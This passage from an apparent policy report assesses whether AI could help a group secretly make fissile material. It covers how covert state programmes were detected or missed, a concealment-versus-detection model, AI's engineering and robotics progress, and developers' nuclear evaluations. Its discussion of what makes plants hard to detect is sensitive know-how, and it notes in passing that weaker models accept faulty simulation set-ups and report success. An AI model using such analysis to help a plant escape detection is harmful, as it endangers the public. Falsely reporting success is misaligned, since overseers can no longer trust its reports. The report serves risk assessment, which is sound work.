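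The technical delays are harder to dismiss. Livermore had hundreds of specialists and all the legal uranium it wanted, and after 26 years it was still finding problems in its test runs. USEC told investors in 1999 that recent work had focused on running the lasers and the separating equipment together. GLE took fifteen years to go from a working prototype to its 2025 demonstration, partly because it lacked money. In both programmes, the difficulty was getting a working laboratory process to run steadily at a larger scale, and money did not solve that quickly.

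AI could plausibly shorten part of this work. Laser enrichment has more unsolved research problems than centrifuges do, and a good model can read old literature, simulate designs and suggest why a test failed. It might have helped Livermore's staff find the causes of their problems sooner, or kept them from pursuing a poor design for years. But they would still have had to build each version and run it long enough to see what went wrong. A non-state group would also start without the staff, equipment or decades of earlier results.

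This makes lasers an odd first choice for a group, even one with excellent advice. Basic centrifuges have worked since the 1960s, and several states have used them to make HEU, whereas nobody is publicly known to have made a weapon's worth of HEU with lasers. A group that chose lasers could use a somewhat smaller building, but it would have to complete a research project as well as deal with all the problems of running a secret plant. AI would have to speed up that research a great deal before lasers became a sensible choice.

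LIS Technologies may soon provide better evidence than any of the older programmes. It is small, it has its first uranium, and its engineers can use current AI models. If a few dozen people reach steady production in a year or two, the technical barrier will look much lower than Livermore's history suggests. However, the company will have had legal supplies and time to fail without needing to hide its work.

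## Evidence on whether a secret plant would be found

A group would have to keep its enrichment plant secret for long enough to build it, repair it and make a weapon's worth of material. Several governments have tried to keep such work secret, and how outsiders learned of it is the best available evidence on whether anyone would notice a group's plant. This evidence is biased because it leaves out any plant that nobody has found.

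### What gives production away

Making fissile material leaves several kinds of traces. Someone has to order equipment and uranium, and the sellers, shippers and banks keep records. Construction work may show up in satellite images. The staff know what they are working on, and one of them may talk to the police, a journalist or a foreign government. Some processes also release heat, gases or particles that instruments can detect from outside the plant.

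The strength of these traces depends mostly on the production route. A reactor big enough for one weapon a year gives off tens of megawatts of heat. Allison and Herzog note that infrared sensors on newer satellites can reveal heat from reactors and enrichment plants. This seems optimistic for a centrifuge plant that draws less power than a supermarket. Bunn thinks there is a reasonable chance of detecting a secret reprocessing plant, but is much less confident about centrifuge plants, which leak only modest amounts of uranium, and leaves open how to find them.

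A small centrifuge plant is therefore most likely to be discovered through its purchases or the people involved. Missing it would be serious, because the next stage, turning fissile material into a weapon, is even harder to observe. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can do this in a small laboratory, which is why monitoring has long concentrated on the production of fissile material.

### How secret state programmes came to light

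Iraq's programme is the worst known failure of detection. It ran for about nine years with thousands of staff, and some of the work took place close to sites under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA recalled in 1992 that the press had speculated about secret activities for some years, but that no hard information had been available. National governments held what little other information there was. *Proliferation Alert!*, a 2015 Belfer Center study by Trevor Findlay, says that the agency discovered Iraq's violation only after the country had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had ordered it to disarm. Davis and Kay reported that the size of the programme surprised the inspectors.

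Iraq kept information about its centrifuge work hidden through four years of inspections, even though the Security Council had given the inspectors far greater powers than they normally have. According to FAS, Iraq released much of this information only after Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programme, left the country in August 1995.

Iraq is a poor guide to what inspectors would miss today, because they mainly checked the sites and materials that a government had declared back then. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and wider access, and also began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole. But the protocol applies only to states that accept it.

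IAEA inspectors had their clearest success in North Korea. They first visited in May 1992, and their analysis of the plutonium the country had declared contradicted its account of when it had made the material. North Korea had carried out at least one more round of reprocessing than it admitted. The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious, since the country had delayed its safeguards agreement for years, and they had samples to analyse. Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* counts four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity and finds that the agency detected violations only in this one.

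North Korea's later enrichment plant stood at Yongbyon, a site that American satellites had photographed since at least the early 1990s. But according to Bunn, outsiders identified the plant only when the North Koreans chose to let the American scientist Siegfried Hecker visit. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a centrifuge plant can escape notice.

In 1985 a Romanian research institute secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. The IAEA learned of this only seven years later, when a new government volunteered the information. The case suggests that a group could practise on a very small scale without being noticed, but it does not show that inspectors would miss a production plant.

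#### Iran

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public on 14 August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington. NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012) says the group described secret sites at Natanz and Arak and the front companies that bought equipment for them.

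American intelligence seems to have made the discovery before the exiles, who often get the credit. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy, cites a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and information about purchases. Arms Control Wonk (2007) adds that, according to Hibbs, the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates of the sites in mid-2002, and that the exiles were wrong about the purpose of one of them.

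Outsiders found Natanz before it could produce anything. When the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003, the pilot plant was nearly ready to operate and a much larger plant was still under construction, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). By Hymans's dating, Iran's weapons project had been running for about eighteen years before outsiders had firm evidence of a plant.

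The most recent example is also from Iran. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never happened. According to a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and intelligence agencies may know more than they do. But for seventeen months the inspectors have been unable to locate a plant they know is somewhere at Isfahan, in one of the most closely watched countries in the world.

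#### Syria

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) gives a detailed account of how American intelligence found it:

| Date | What American intelligence knew |
|---|---|
| From 2001 | North Korean nuclear organisations were working with senior Syrians |
| 2003 | The contacts were probably nuclear |
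| 2005 | There was a joint project somewhere in eastern Syria |
| 2005–2006 | Satellite images of the region showed a large unidentified building |
| Spring 2007 | Photographs taken inside and outside showed that it was a reactor |

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Israel had reportedly reviewed its intelligence on the region after failing to notice Libya's purchases from the Khan network. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later presented the case as an example of good intelligence work, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). The effort succeeded, but identifying the building took about six years from the start of construction, and by August 2007 the reactor could have been within weeks or months of starting up.

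Reactors are supposed to be easier to find than other kinds of plant. Syria's still took a long time to find, even though analysts had known for years which two countries were involved.

### Who would be looking for a group

IAEA safeguards rest on agreements with governments. Inspectors have no general right to search a warehouse that a group has rented, and the group would not declare its uranium to them. Police, customs officers and intelligence agencies would have to find the plant.

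The authorities' record with nuclear plots is mixed. Bunn says that they disrupted several plots linked to al-Qaeda after the September 2001 attacks, but that the Japanese authorities broke up Aum Shinrikyo only after it had used nerve gas. Australian customs officers had earlier missed the significance of Aum's luggage. None of these cases involved a working production plant, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the authorities would find one.

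A group would be more exposed to searches than a state, because police who have good reason to suspect a building in their own country can get a warrant. Analysts suspected Natanz for about a year and Syria's project for several years, and neither government had to let anyone in to check. Once someone became suspicious, a group would therefore have less time to carry on than these states did, except in territory that no government controls.

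But someone has to become suspicious first. American analysts started watching Syria because they recognised the North Korean officials meeting Syrian leaders. A group with no known nuclear connections might attract attention only through a purchase, an accident or an informant.

AI could also make detection less likely without helping anyone to hide. If better advice let a group build a plant faster, the authorities would have less time to find it. If Syria had finished its reactor a year earlier, the reactor could have been running before the decisive photographs arrived. A group that used AI in place of some of its specialists would also have fewer people who might inform on it.

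### A model of concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog published a mathematical model of the contest between concealing a nuclear programme and detecting one in September 2025. They score proliferators' ability to conceal a programme, which starts at 20, and the rest of the world's ability to detect one, which starts at 50. Concealment rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. Detection rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve it after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's programme.

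The chance that an attempt is detected depends on the gap between the two indices:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The gap is concealment minus detection, and e is about 2.718. The 0.1 means that there is always at least a 10% chance of detection. (An earlier equation in the article has the opposite sign as printed, which would make better concealment easier to detect. The published results fit the version given here.)

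In the model, the chance of detection falls steeply, from 89% when concealment is five points behind detection to 21% when it is five points ahead. The result therefore depends mainly on the date when concealment overtakes detection.

Allison and Herzog assume that states make secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or 0.5 over ten years. If AI progress is fast, concealment overtakes detection after 1.1 years, and about 90% of attempts in the remaining 8.9 years go undetected. That gives an expected 0.40 undetected attempts (8.9 × 0.05 × 0.9), or about four in five of the assumed total. The chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade is then about one in three.

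The table gives the results for three speeds of AI progress. The overtaking dates follow from the model's equations.

| AI progress (time for concealment to double at first) | Concealment overtakes detection | Undetected attempts in ten years | Overtaking date with heavy investment in detection | Undetected attempts with heavy investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (3 years) | 6.3 years | 0.17 | Not within ten years | About 0 |
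| Medium (25 months) | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| Fast (7 months) | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

Heavy investment means three large improvements in detection, in years one, three and six, instead of two modest ones in years three and seven. It works very well if AI progress is slow. If progress is fast, detection falls behind only about four months later than it otherwise would, because most of the improvements arrive too late. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would have to rely more on controlling the technology and on reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb if progress is fast.

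States may make more attempts if they think they can get away with it, so the estimates also include a case in which the assumed rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its original level. With fast AI progress, the expected number of undetected attempts then rises from 0.40 to 1.44, or 0.90 with heavy investment. Most of that increase comes from assuming more attempts, since nearly all attempts already go undetected in the fast scenario.

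### How much the model's results depend on its inputs

Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way of organising the problem, not a forecast. They chose the two indices, which do not measure anything directly. The fast scenario assumes that the ability to hide a nuclear programme grows at the rate observed for some AI capabilities, doubling every seven months. That is a very large step, because an AI model that can do twice as much does not halve the amount of uranium a plant needs or the number of suppliers who might report an order.

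The starting point is also hard to reconcile with history. A gap of 30 points in favour of detection gives a secret attempt less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping notice. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope of the curve to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, but their numbers imply near-perfect detection at first. No one who had followed the discovery of North Korea's centrifuge plant would have put the odds that high. In the fast scenario, detection has almost completely failed a few years later, which seems too pessimistic.

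The ceiling on concealment matters most for non-state groups. It represents the limits that materials and physics place on a programme, however good its advice. Allison and Herzog set it at 120, while detection never rises above 59 with ordinary improvements or 82 with heavy investment. In their model, material limits therefore delay the point at which concealment overtakes detection but never prevent it. With a ceiling of 45, just below where detection starts, the same equations give less than 0.01 undetected attempts in ten years, even with fast AI progress. The model cannot be used to determine the right ceiling, which depends on how far a plant's needs for uranium, machines and people can shrink.

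Another weakness is that the model gives each attempt a single chance of being detected, based on the balance between concealment and detection when the attempt begins. Real programmes last for years, and Syria's came to light near the end. If the minimum 10% chance applied separately to each year, the authorities would have about a 41% chance of detecting a five-year attempt, even when concealment was far ahead of detection.

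The article's tests of the model are not entirely reliable. It reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the number of undetected attempts in the fast scenarios, but the equation above gives a fall from 0.40 to only about 0.38. The near-zero result for slow progress with heavy investment is correct but fragile, because concealment would overtake detection about four months after the ten-year period unless governments made further improvements.

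Most importantly, the model is about states. Allison and Herzog get their rate of 0.05 new secret programmes a year by assuming that each of about ten technically advanced countries has a 0.5% chance a year of starting one. They check this against the secret programmes discovered since 1991, which give a rate of 0.06 when the two that began before then are left out. That check counts only programmes that someone found. Neither figure measures how often a terrorist group would try, and the detection index does not account for the police. The model is useful for showing that improvements in detection do little good if they come late, but its numbers do not estimate the chance that a group would escape notice.

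### What AI has done for detection

AI can also help people search for secret plants, and Allison and Herzog's 2025 survey of the field describes several uses. Analysts use AI to sort satellite images, and researchers have combined it with thermal images, with some early promise. Intelligence agencies use it to look for suspicious patterns in trade, shipping and financial records. The IAEA is applying machine learning and "digital twins" to remote monitoring. A digital twin is a computer copy of a plant, and inspectors can compare its predicted behaviour with the real plant's.

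Digital twins and automated cameras help inspectors watch plants they already know about, so these tools would do little to expose a secret one. Searching trade records is more relevant, because any group would have to buy equipment and materials, but it would also produce many false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary shipments would give investigators 1,000 innocent cases to check for every million shipments, and perhaps no real ones.

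AI would have plenty of material to analyze. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Those images can cover only a tiny part of the world's buildings, so someone must choose where to look. Software that could search much larger areas without a tip might find sites that no analyst had thought to examine.

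There is little public evidence of such a breakthrough since 2025. In October 2026, the notice for a National Academies webinar, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, still said only that AI "may offer new tools" for tasks such as monitoring nuclear materials and facilities. Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep their best methods secret, so they may be using AI more effectively than published accounts suggest. International inspectors probably face more obstacles to using it. Allison and Herzog warn that promising software can go unused for years while agencies test it and governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. They propose a joint programme of governments, inspectors and technology companies to get new tools into use faster.

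Better image analysis might have found Syria's building sooner, but it would not necessarily have shown what the building was for. American analysts had satellite images of it by 2006 and still needed photographs from inside to be sure of its purpose.

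## What AI has sped up in engineering and manufacturing

How much sooner AI could get a secret plant working depends on how good AI is at ordinary engineering and how much of the work is engineering. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that AI could improve the production of fissile material and that earlier writers on AI and nuclear weapons had largely ignored the subject.

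### The 2023 argument

He and Degtyarev expected AI to help with fault detection, optimisation and discovery. For fault detection, engineers train a program on readings from a machine that is running normally. When later readings drift from that pattern, the program warns the operators, who can repair the machine before it breaks. For optimisation, a program learns how a process's settings or a part's shape affect the result, then searches for better ones. An example of discovery is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins. He and Degtyarev thought discovery had the most potential, but said it was still at an early stage in nuclear science.

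Most of their evidence comes from other industries. They cite AI that spots faults in pumps, sets up racing cars, lays out computer chips and plans delivery routes. Two of the three studies they cite on running industrial centrifuges with neural networks are about olive oil. They also cite a 2002 study of uranium centrifuges from a Brazilian journal. Brazil already had an enrichment programme by then, so the study is weak evidence of what AI would do for beginners.

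These methods also need data. He and Degtyarev say that industry's tools could be adapted for nuclear plants if data from the machines were available. Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, a report on a workshop in Vienna, also note that machine learning needs a large amount of good data. An operator with thousands of centrifuges has years of records, including of breakdowns, while a group building its first machine has none. The AI that He and Degtyarev describe would therefore mostly help countries that already enrich uranium. They sensibly conclude from this that governments should control the data, since the algorithms are available to everyone.

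Since 2023, general-purpose models have reduced the need for training data from large numbers of working machines. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has learned a great deal of engineering from text, and it can work on a part it has never seen by using the results of a simulation, provided the simulation matches reality.

### Recent results in hardware design

The most detailed test of this kind involved a stent, a small mesh tube that doctors expand inside a narrowed artery. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the design of a magnesium stent and asked it to reduce the strain that builds up in the bends when the stent opens. The model could change about 1,650 values in the computer drawing, but it could not use more metal or make the opened stent narrower. It had 15 simulations, each taking about two hours.

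GPT-6 Astra reduced the strain by 32%, at a cost of $19 in model fees. Tosca, a program that engineers already use to improve the shape of parts, reduced it by about 10% from the same starting design and then made no further progress. To check whether the model was using the simulation results or only its general knowledge, Starostina and colleagues shuffled the results between the bends. The model then predicted the highest strain where the shuffled results put it, which shows that it was using the results and that bad ones would have misled it.

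An earlier design by the same model had 25% less strain than the original in the simulation the model used. The improvement fell to 14% in a more realistic simulation that included squeezing the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal. Both results came before anyone had made a physical stent.

People also did essential preparation by writing the simulation set-up and describing the stent in a form the model could edit. Starostina and colleagues left the set-up to a person because weaker models accept faulty set-ups and report success. This is a serious limit for beginners, who would have trouble noticing that a simulation was wrong, though better models may learn to catch such mistakes.

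AI has gone further in electronics, where designers already do most of the work on a computer. Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt to Prototype*, had an AI agent design a satellite-navigation antenna with its filter and amplifier on one circuit board. The agent operated three professional design programs by itself and produced a design ready for manufacture. The engineers supplied the specification, decided on trade-offs and reviewed the design, which is the part of the work that depends most on knowing what makes a good antenna.

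When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed a 3D model of a car transmission that the AI had made. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) took this as a sign of much better spatial reasoning. It probably is, but a picture of a transmission doesn't show whether the gears would hold up in use.

Models also make elementary mistakes when they work without checks. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) lists arithmetic slips, wrong units, formulas used outside the range where they apply, and confident but unsupported answers. To address these, it provides a library of 33 packages of instructions and tested programs. The model decides which programs to run, and the programs do the calculations. Such errors are therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stay unreliable. Checking a calculation is much easier than checking whether a machine will run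 for a year.

None of these studies gives a good measure of how much time engineers save. *DUCTILE* (2026), which tested AI agents on engineering analysis for product development, involved only two engineers. It warns against generalising from them and says a larger trial should measure accuracy and completion time. The reference list in He and Degtyarev includes two claims of time saved, both from companies describing their own work: General Electric said in 2019 that it was using AI to halve product design times, and a software firm said its product had halved the time a racing team spent setting up its car. Halving the time would be useful, but modest compared with what AI has done in other fields.

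### Why mathematics and software moved faster

AI has advanced much further in work that happens entirely on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

The best-known measure of AI progress in software is the "time horizon" used by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half its attempts. METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with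 much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. No comparable measure exists for AI's progress in building machines.

The gap exists mainly because a computer can check a proof or run a program almost at once. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of problems, with automatic feedback on which of its answers were right. Newsroom America reports that progress has been weaker where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

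Some engineering work can be tested quickly, as software can. Simulations take hours, so AI models will probably keep getting better at designing parts that people know how to simulate. Testing the finished machine takes much longer, and a failed test can destroy the part that the engineers wanted to examine. Livermore's laser programme was still finding new problems in its test runs after 26 years.

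### Robots

A robot that could do skilled manual work might replace some of the technicians a plant needs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots on 10 November 2026. Humanoid robots using it worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, moving metal brackets from bins into containers in the right order. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robots succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long the work took. It described the project as a proof of concept.

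Results on other tasks were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, both up from 0% with the earlier system. Those are large improvements for a single release, but the robot still fails at the dustpan task about half the time and is far from replacing a skilled machinist.

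General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid, giving each model five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and then ten scored attempts in new rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time, which is the result most relevant to a factory, though the simulation leaves out parts that stick or are the wrong size. The models did worse at household tasks. None got an item of laundry into the washing machine and finished the task there, and they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

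The pace at which robots are improving is a better reason for concern than their current abilities. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-evaluation company Playground, tracks five sets of robot tasks. It reports that the share of these tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

Experts have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly robots would improve. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions that household robots were about ten years away, including one from 1983. It also reports that Claude models controlling a simulated robot often misunderstood their surroundings, in tests designed to bring out failures. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a specialist describes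 setting manual tasks he thought were very hard, such as putting a key into a lock. Robots did them within months, and he said he had "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers.

The same specialist explained that these robots learn by demonstration. Someone does the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and the developers train a model on the recordings. A group would therefore need a person who could already do the task, which makes these robots a poor source of skills that nobody in the group has.

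Robots would also add labor, which most armed groups don't lack. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of willing workers to make its rifles, but it lacked people who could make precise parts reliably. A model that guided human workers would probably help such a group more than a robot would, and tests of chatbots on nuclear topics are better evidence about that kind of help.

### The dispute over 3D printing

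Writers on proliferation had a similar argument about 3D printing, which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that the technology could make it easier for countries to build nuclear weapons. They thought a digital file could contain much of the know-how that used to belong to skilled workers. A file is also easier to send across a border than a crate of parts, which customs officers can stop.

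Amy Nelson, an arms control specialist, replied the same year in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* that the technology did not yet justify the fear. Printers that could make demanding metal parts were expensive and took skill to use well. On this view, printing still required tacit knowledge, but from different workers.

Nelson has been right so far. No country or group is publicly known to have made fissile material with printed machines, although metal printers have improved a great deal and many industries now use them. Governments have still acted on the warning. In September 2024 the United States added some metal printers to its export controls, which already covered many other machine tools.

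AI could reopen the dispute because it might supply some of the operator's skill. The laboratory behind *Mechanical Engineering Skills* has already used AI to plan print jobs and watch for faults during printing. If such tools work well, a file and a printer might come closer to posing the threat Kroenig and Volpe feared. Even then, someone would have to test the printed part, and printing would not provide uranium, a building or a working plant. Kroenig and Volpe were also writing about states, which could afford the printers and failed prints more easily than non-state groups.

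### How much faster design could shorten a project

Speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and engineers now express it as a formula known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose design and troubleshooting take three years of a ten-year project (p = 0.3), and AI makes them ten times faster (s = 10). They would then take 0.3 years, but the other seven years of work would be unchanged, so the project would take 7.3 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.4 times. Even if AI made design and troubleshooting instant, the project would still take seven years.

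These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the shares for a real enrichment programme. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Share of a ten-year effort that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 years | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 70% | 6.5 years | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
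| 90% | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |

Above a certain speedup, the share of the work that AI can speed up matters much more than how much faster it does that work. If the share is 30%, going from ten times as fast to instant saves less than four months. Raising the share to 50% at ten times the speed saves almost two years.

Installing equipment can take years, however good the design is. At the rate engineers at Iraq's Tarmiya plant were installing separators in 1990, filling the main hall would have taken nearly six years. Iraq would presumably have got faster with practice, and a group that wanted one bomb could use a smaller plant. But the group would still have to wait for deliveries, install the equipment and run it long enough to make the material.

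The formula can even overstate the benefit, because it assumes that tasks follow one another, while real projects do several at once. If a group designed its machines while looking for uranium, and the search took longer, faster design would save no time.

AI research is a real example of how AI affects the speed of a whole project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company that makes Claude. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase was probably due to AI. By Amdahl's law, a project can double its speed only if at least half of the original work can be sped up.

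Anthropic has some of the world's best AI and does nearly all of this research on computers, yet the whole process had become only about twice as fast. An enrichment programme has far more physical work and waiting, so it would probably gain less from the same tools. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

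### How AI could change more than the design stage

The weakest assumption in the calculation of 7.3 years is that the other seven years are fixed. Part of that time is spent building things that don't work. Better advice could prevent some of those failures, which would shorten construction and testing as well as design.

In a second invented example, a ten-year effort consists of three years of design, two of construction and five of testing. Each test takes a year and has a one-in-five chance of success, so the group needs five tests on average. If AI makes design ten times faster and raises the chance of success to one in two, the group needs only two tests on average, and the effort takes 4.3 years. The better odds account for three of the 5.7 years saved, and faster design accounts for the rest.

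A shorter effort would also be easier to keep secret. If the authorities had a 10% chance of finding the group each year, a ten-year effort would go undetected about 35% of the time, a 7.3-year effort about 46%, and a 4.3-year effort about 64%.

The stent study is some evidence that AI can get more out of each test. GPT-6 Astra improved the design with 15 simulations, while conventional optimisers that search freely would need hundreds or thousands to handle so many values. But the model had data on the strain at every point in the simulated metal. People whose machine has broken may have only a few sensor readings and some fragments, and may not know which of several faults came first. These engineering studies don't measure how well AI can diagnose a real machine from so little, which is probably their most important gap.

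AI might also partly replace scarce specialists, such as the German engineers who helped Iraq with its centrifuges. The agent that designed the antenna did some of an expert's work, but professional engineers were still there to set the requirements and catch mistakes. A group without engineers would have to rely on the model's answers without being able to judge them.

The largest change would come from a simpler way of making fissile material, the kind of discovery He and Degtyarev thought had the most potential. AI's recent record in mathematics makes it unwise to rule out such a discovery. But unlike a proof, which is finished once a computer has checked it, a new enrichment method would still have to work in a plant. Laser enrichment looked promising in the early 1970s, and its first commercial plant is still at least three years away.

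## Tests of AI models on nuclear questions

Developers have tested AI models on nuclear topics since at least 2024, but no published test measures whether a model can help someone produce fissile material. OpenAI has published scores on nuclear exam questions. Anthropic relies on US government testers and does not publish what they find.

### What developers have published

The most detailed public scores are for o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They appear in its system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. OpenAI tested o1 on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering, chosen mainly for their relevance to proliferation. The topics included enrichment technology, reactor physics, theft of nuclear material and weapon physics. The released version of o1 did 20% better than the older GPT-4o. That figure covers all the topics, so it doesn't show how well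 o1 answered the enrichment questions.

OpenAI also used 87 harder questions, which it said required expert and tacit knowledge, although written questions measure tacit knowledge poorly. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, wrote both sets of questions. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 70% on the harder set. With so few questions, chance alone could move that score by about ten percentage points either way.

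OpenAI believed that o1, with its protections in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. But OpenAI warned that it had used no classified information, so it could not assess certain steps, and that a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy's involvement. Models have improved so much since 2024 that this conclusion is now mostly of historical interest.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as a single area of risk. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests, indicates that Google's tests covered nuclear topics. However, a threshold shared by four kinds of weapon is a poor measure of nuclear ability, because a model could reach it through biology alone.

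Amazon also groups the four together, but it has used a wider range of methods. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues combined automated tests with uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, proposed a more careful way to measure uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their framework tests whether a model makes non-experts materially better at planning an attack than public tools alone would. That is the right comparison, because a group without the model would still have search engines and textbooks. But the framework measures planning, and having a plan does not mean a group can carry it out. Libya had plans for a reprocessing plant but never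 began to build it.

xAI chose not to test at all. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the company does not evaluate nuclear capabilities, and cites the strength of existing efforts against proliferation. This would be a reasonable argument if a group had to steal its material, because a chatbot cannot open a guarded vault. It is weaker if AI could help a group make the material.

### How nuclear risk left Anthropic's system cards

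Anthropic used to publish more about nuclear risk than it does now. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, it explained that it ran no nuclear tests itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons, had been evaluating Anthropic's models under a partnership that began in early 2024. The NNSA gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so the company may not know which steps its models could help with.

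The card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, still grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one heading. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had long sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter protections. When Anthropic released their successors in November, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Fable's protections as covering cybersecurity and biology.

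The cards follow a change in company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the levels of ability at which the company thinks a model needs stronger protections. In March 2025, Anthropic added a level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop any of the four kinds of weapon. The July 2026 version has levels for chemical and biological weapons but not for nuclear ones. It mentions "weapons development" only as an example of a field where AI might automate research, and says that for now Anthropic will evaluate only the automation of AI research. Anthropic probably removed the nuclear level when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, because its list of later changes doesn't mention the removal.

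Testing has not necessarily stopped. Anthropic still covers radiological and nuclear threats in a separate framework, which it publishes to comply with a California law. But less information about the tests is now public, while the models have become much more capable.

### Why secrecy limits public testing

Testers need to know the right answers to judge a model's responses. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts data on making fissile material and designing weapons unless the government has declassified it. A company without access to secret information can therefore ask a model only about what is public, and may be unable to recognise a correct answer that goes further.

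Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

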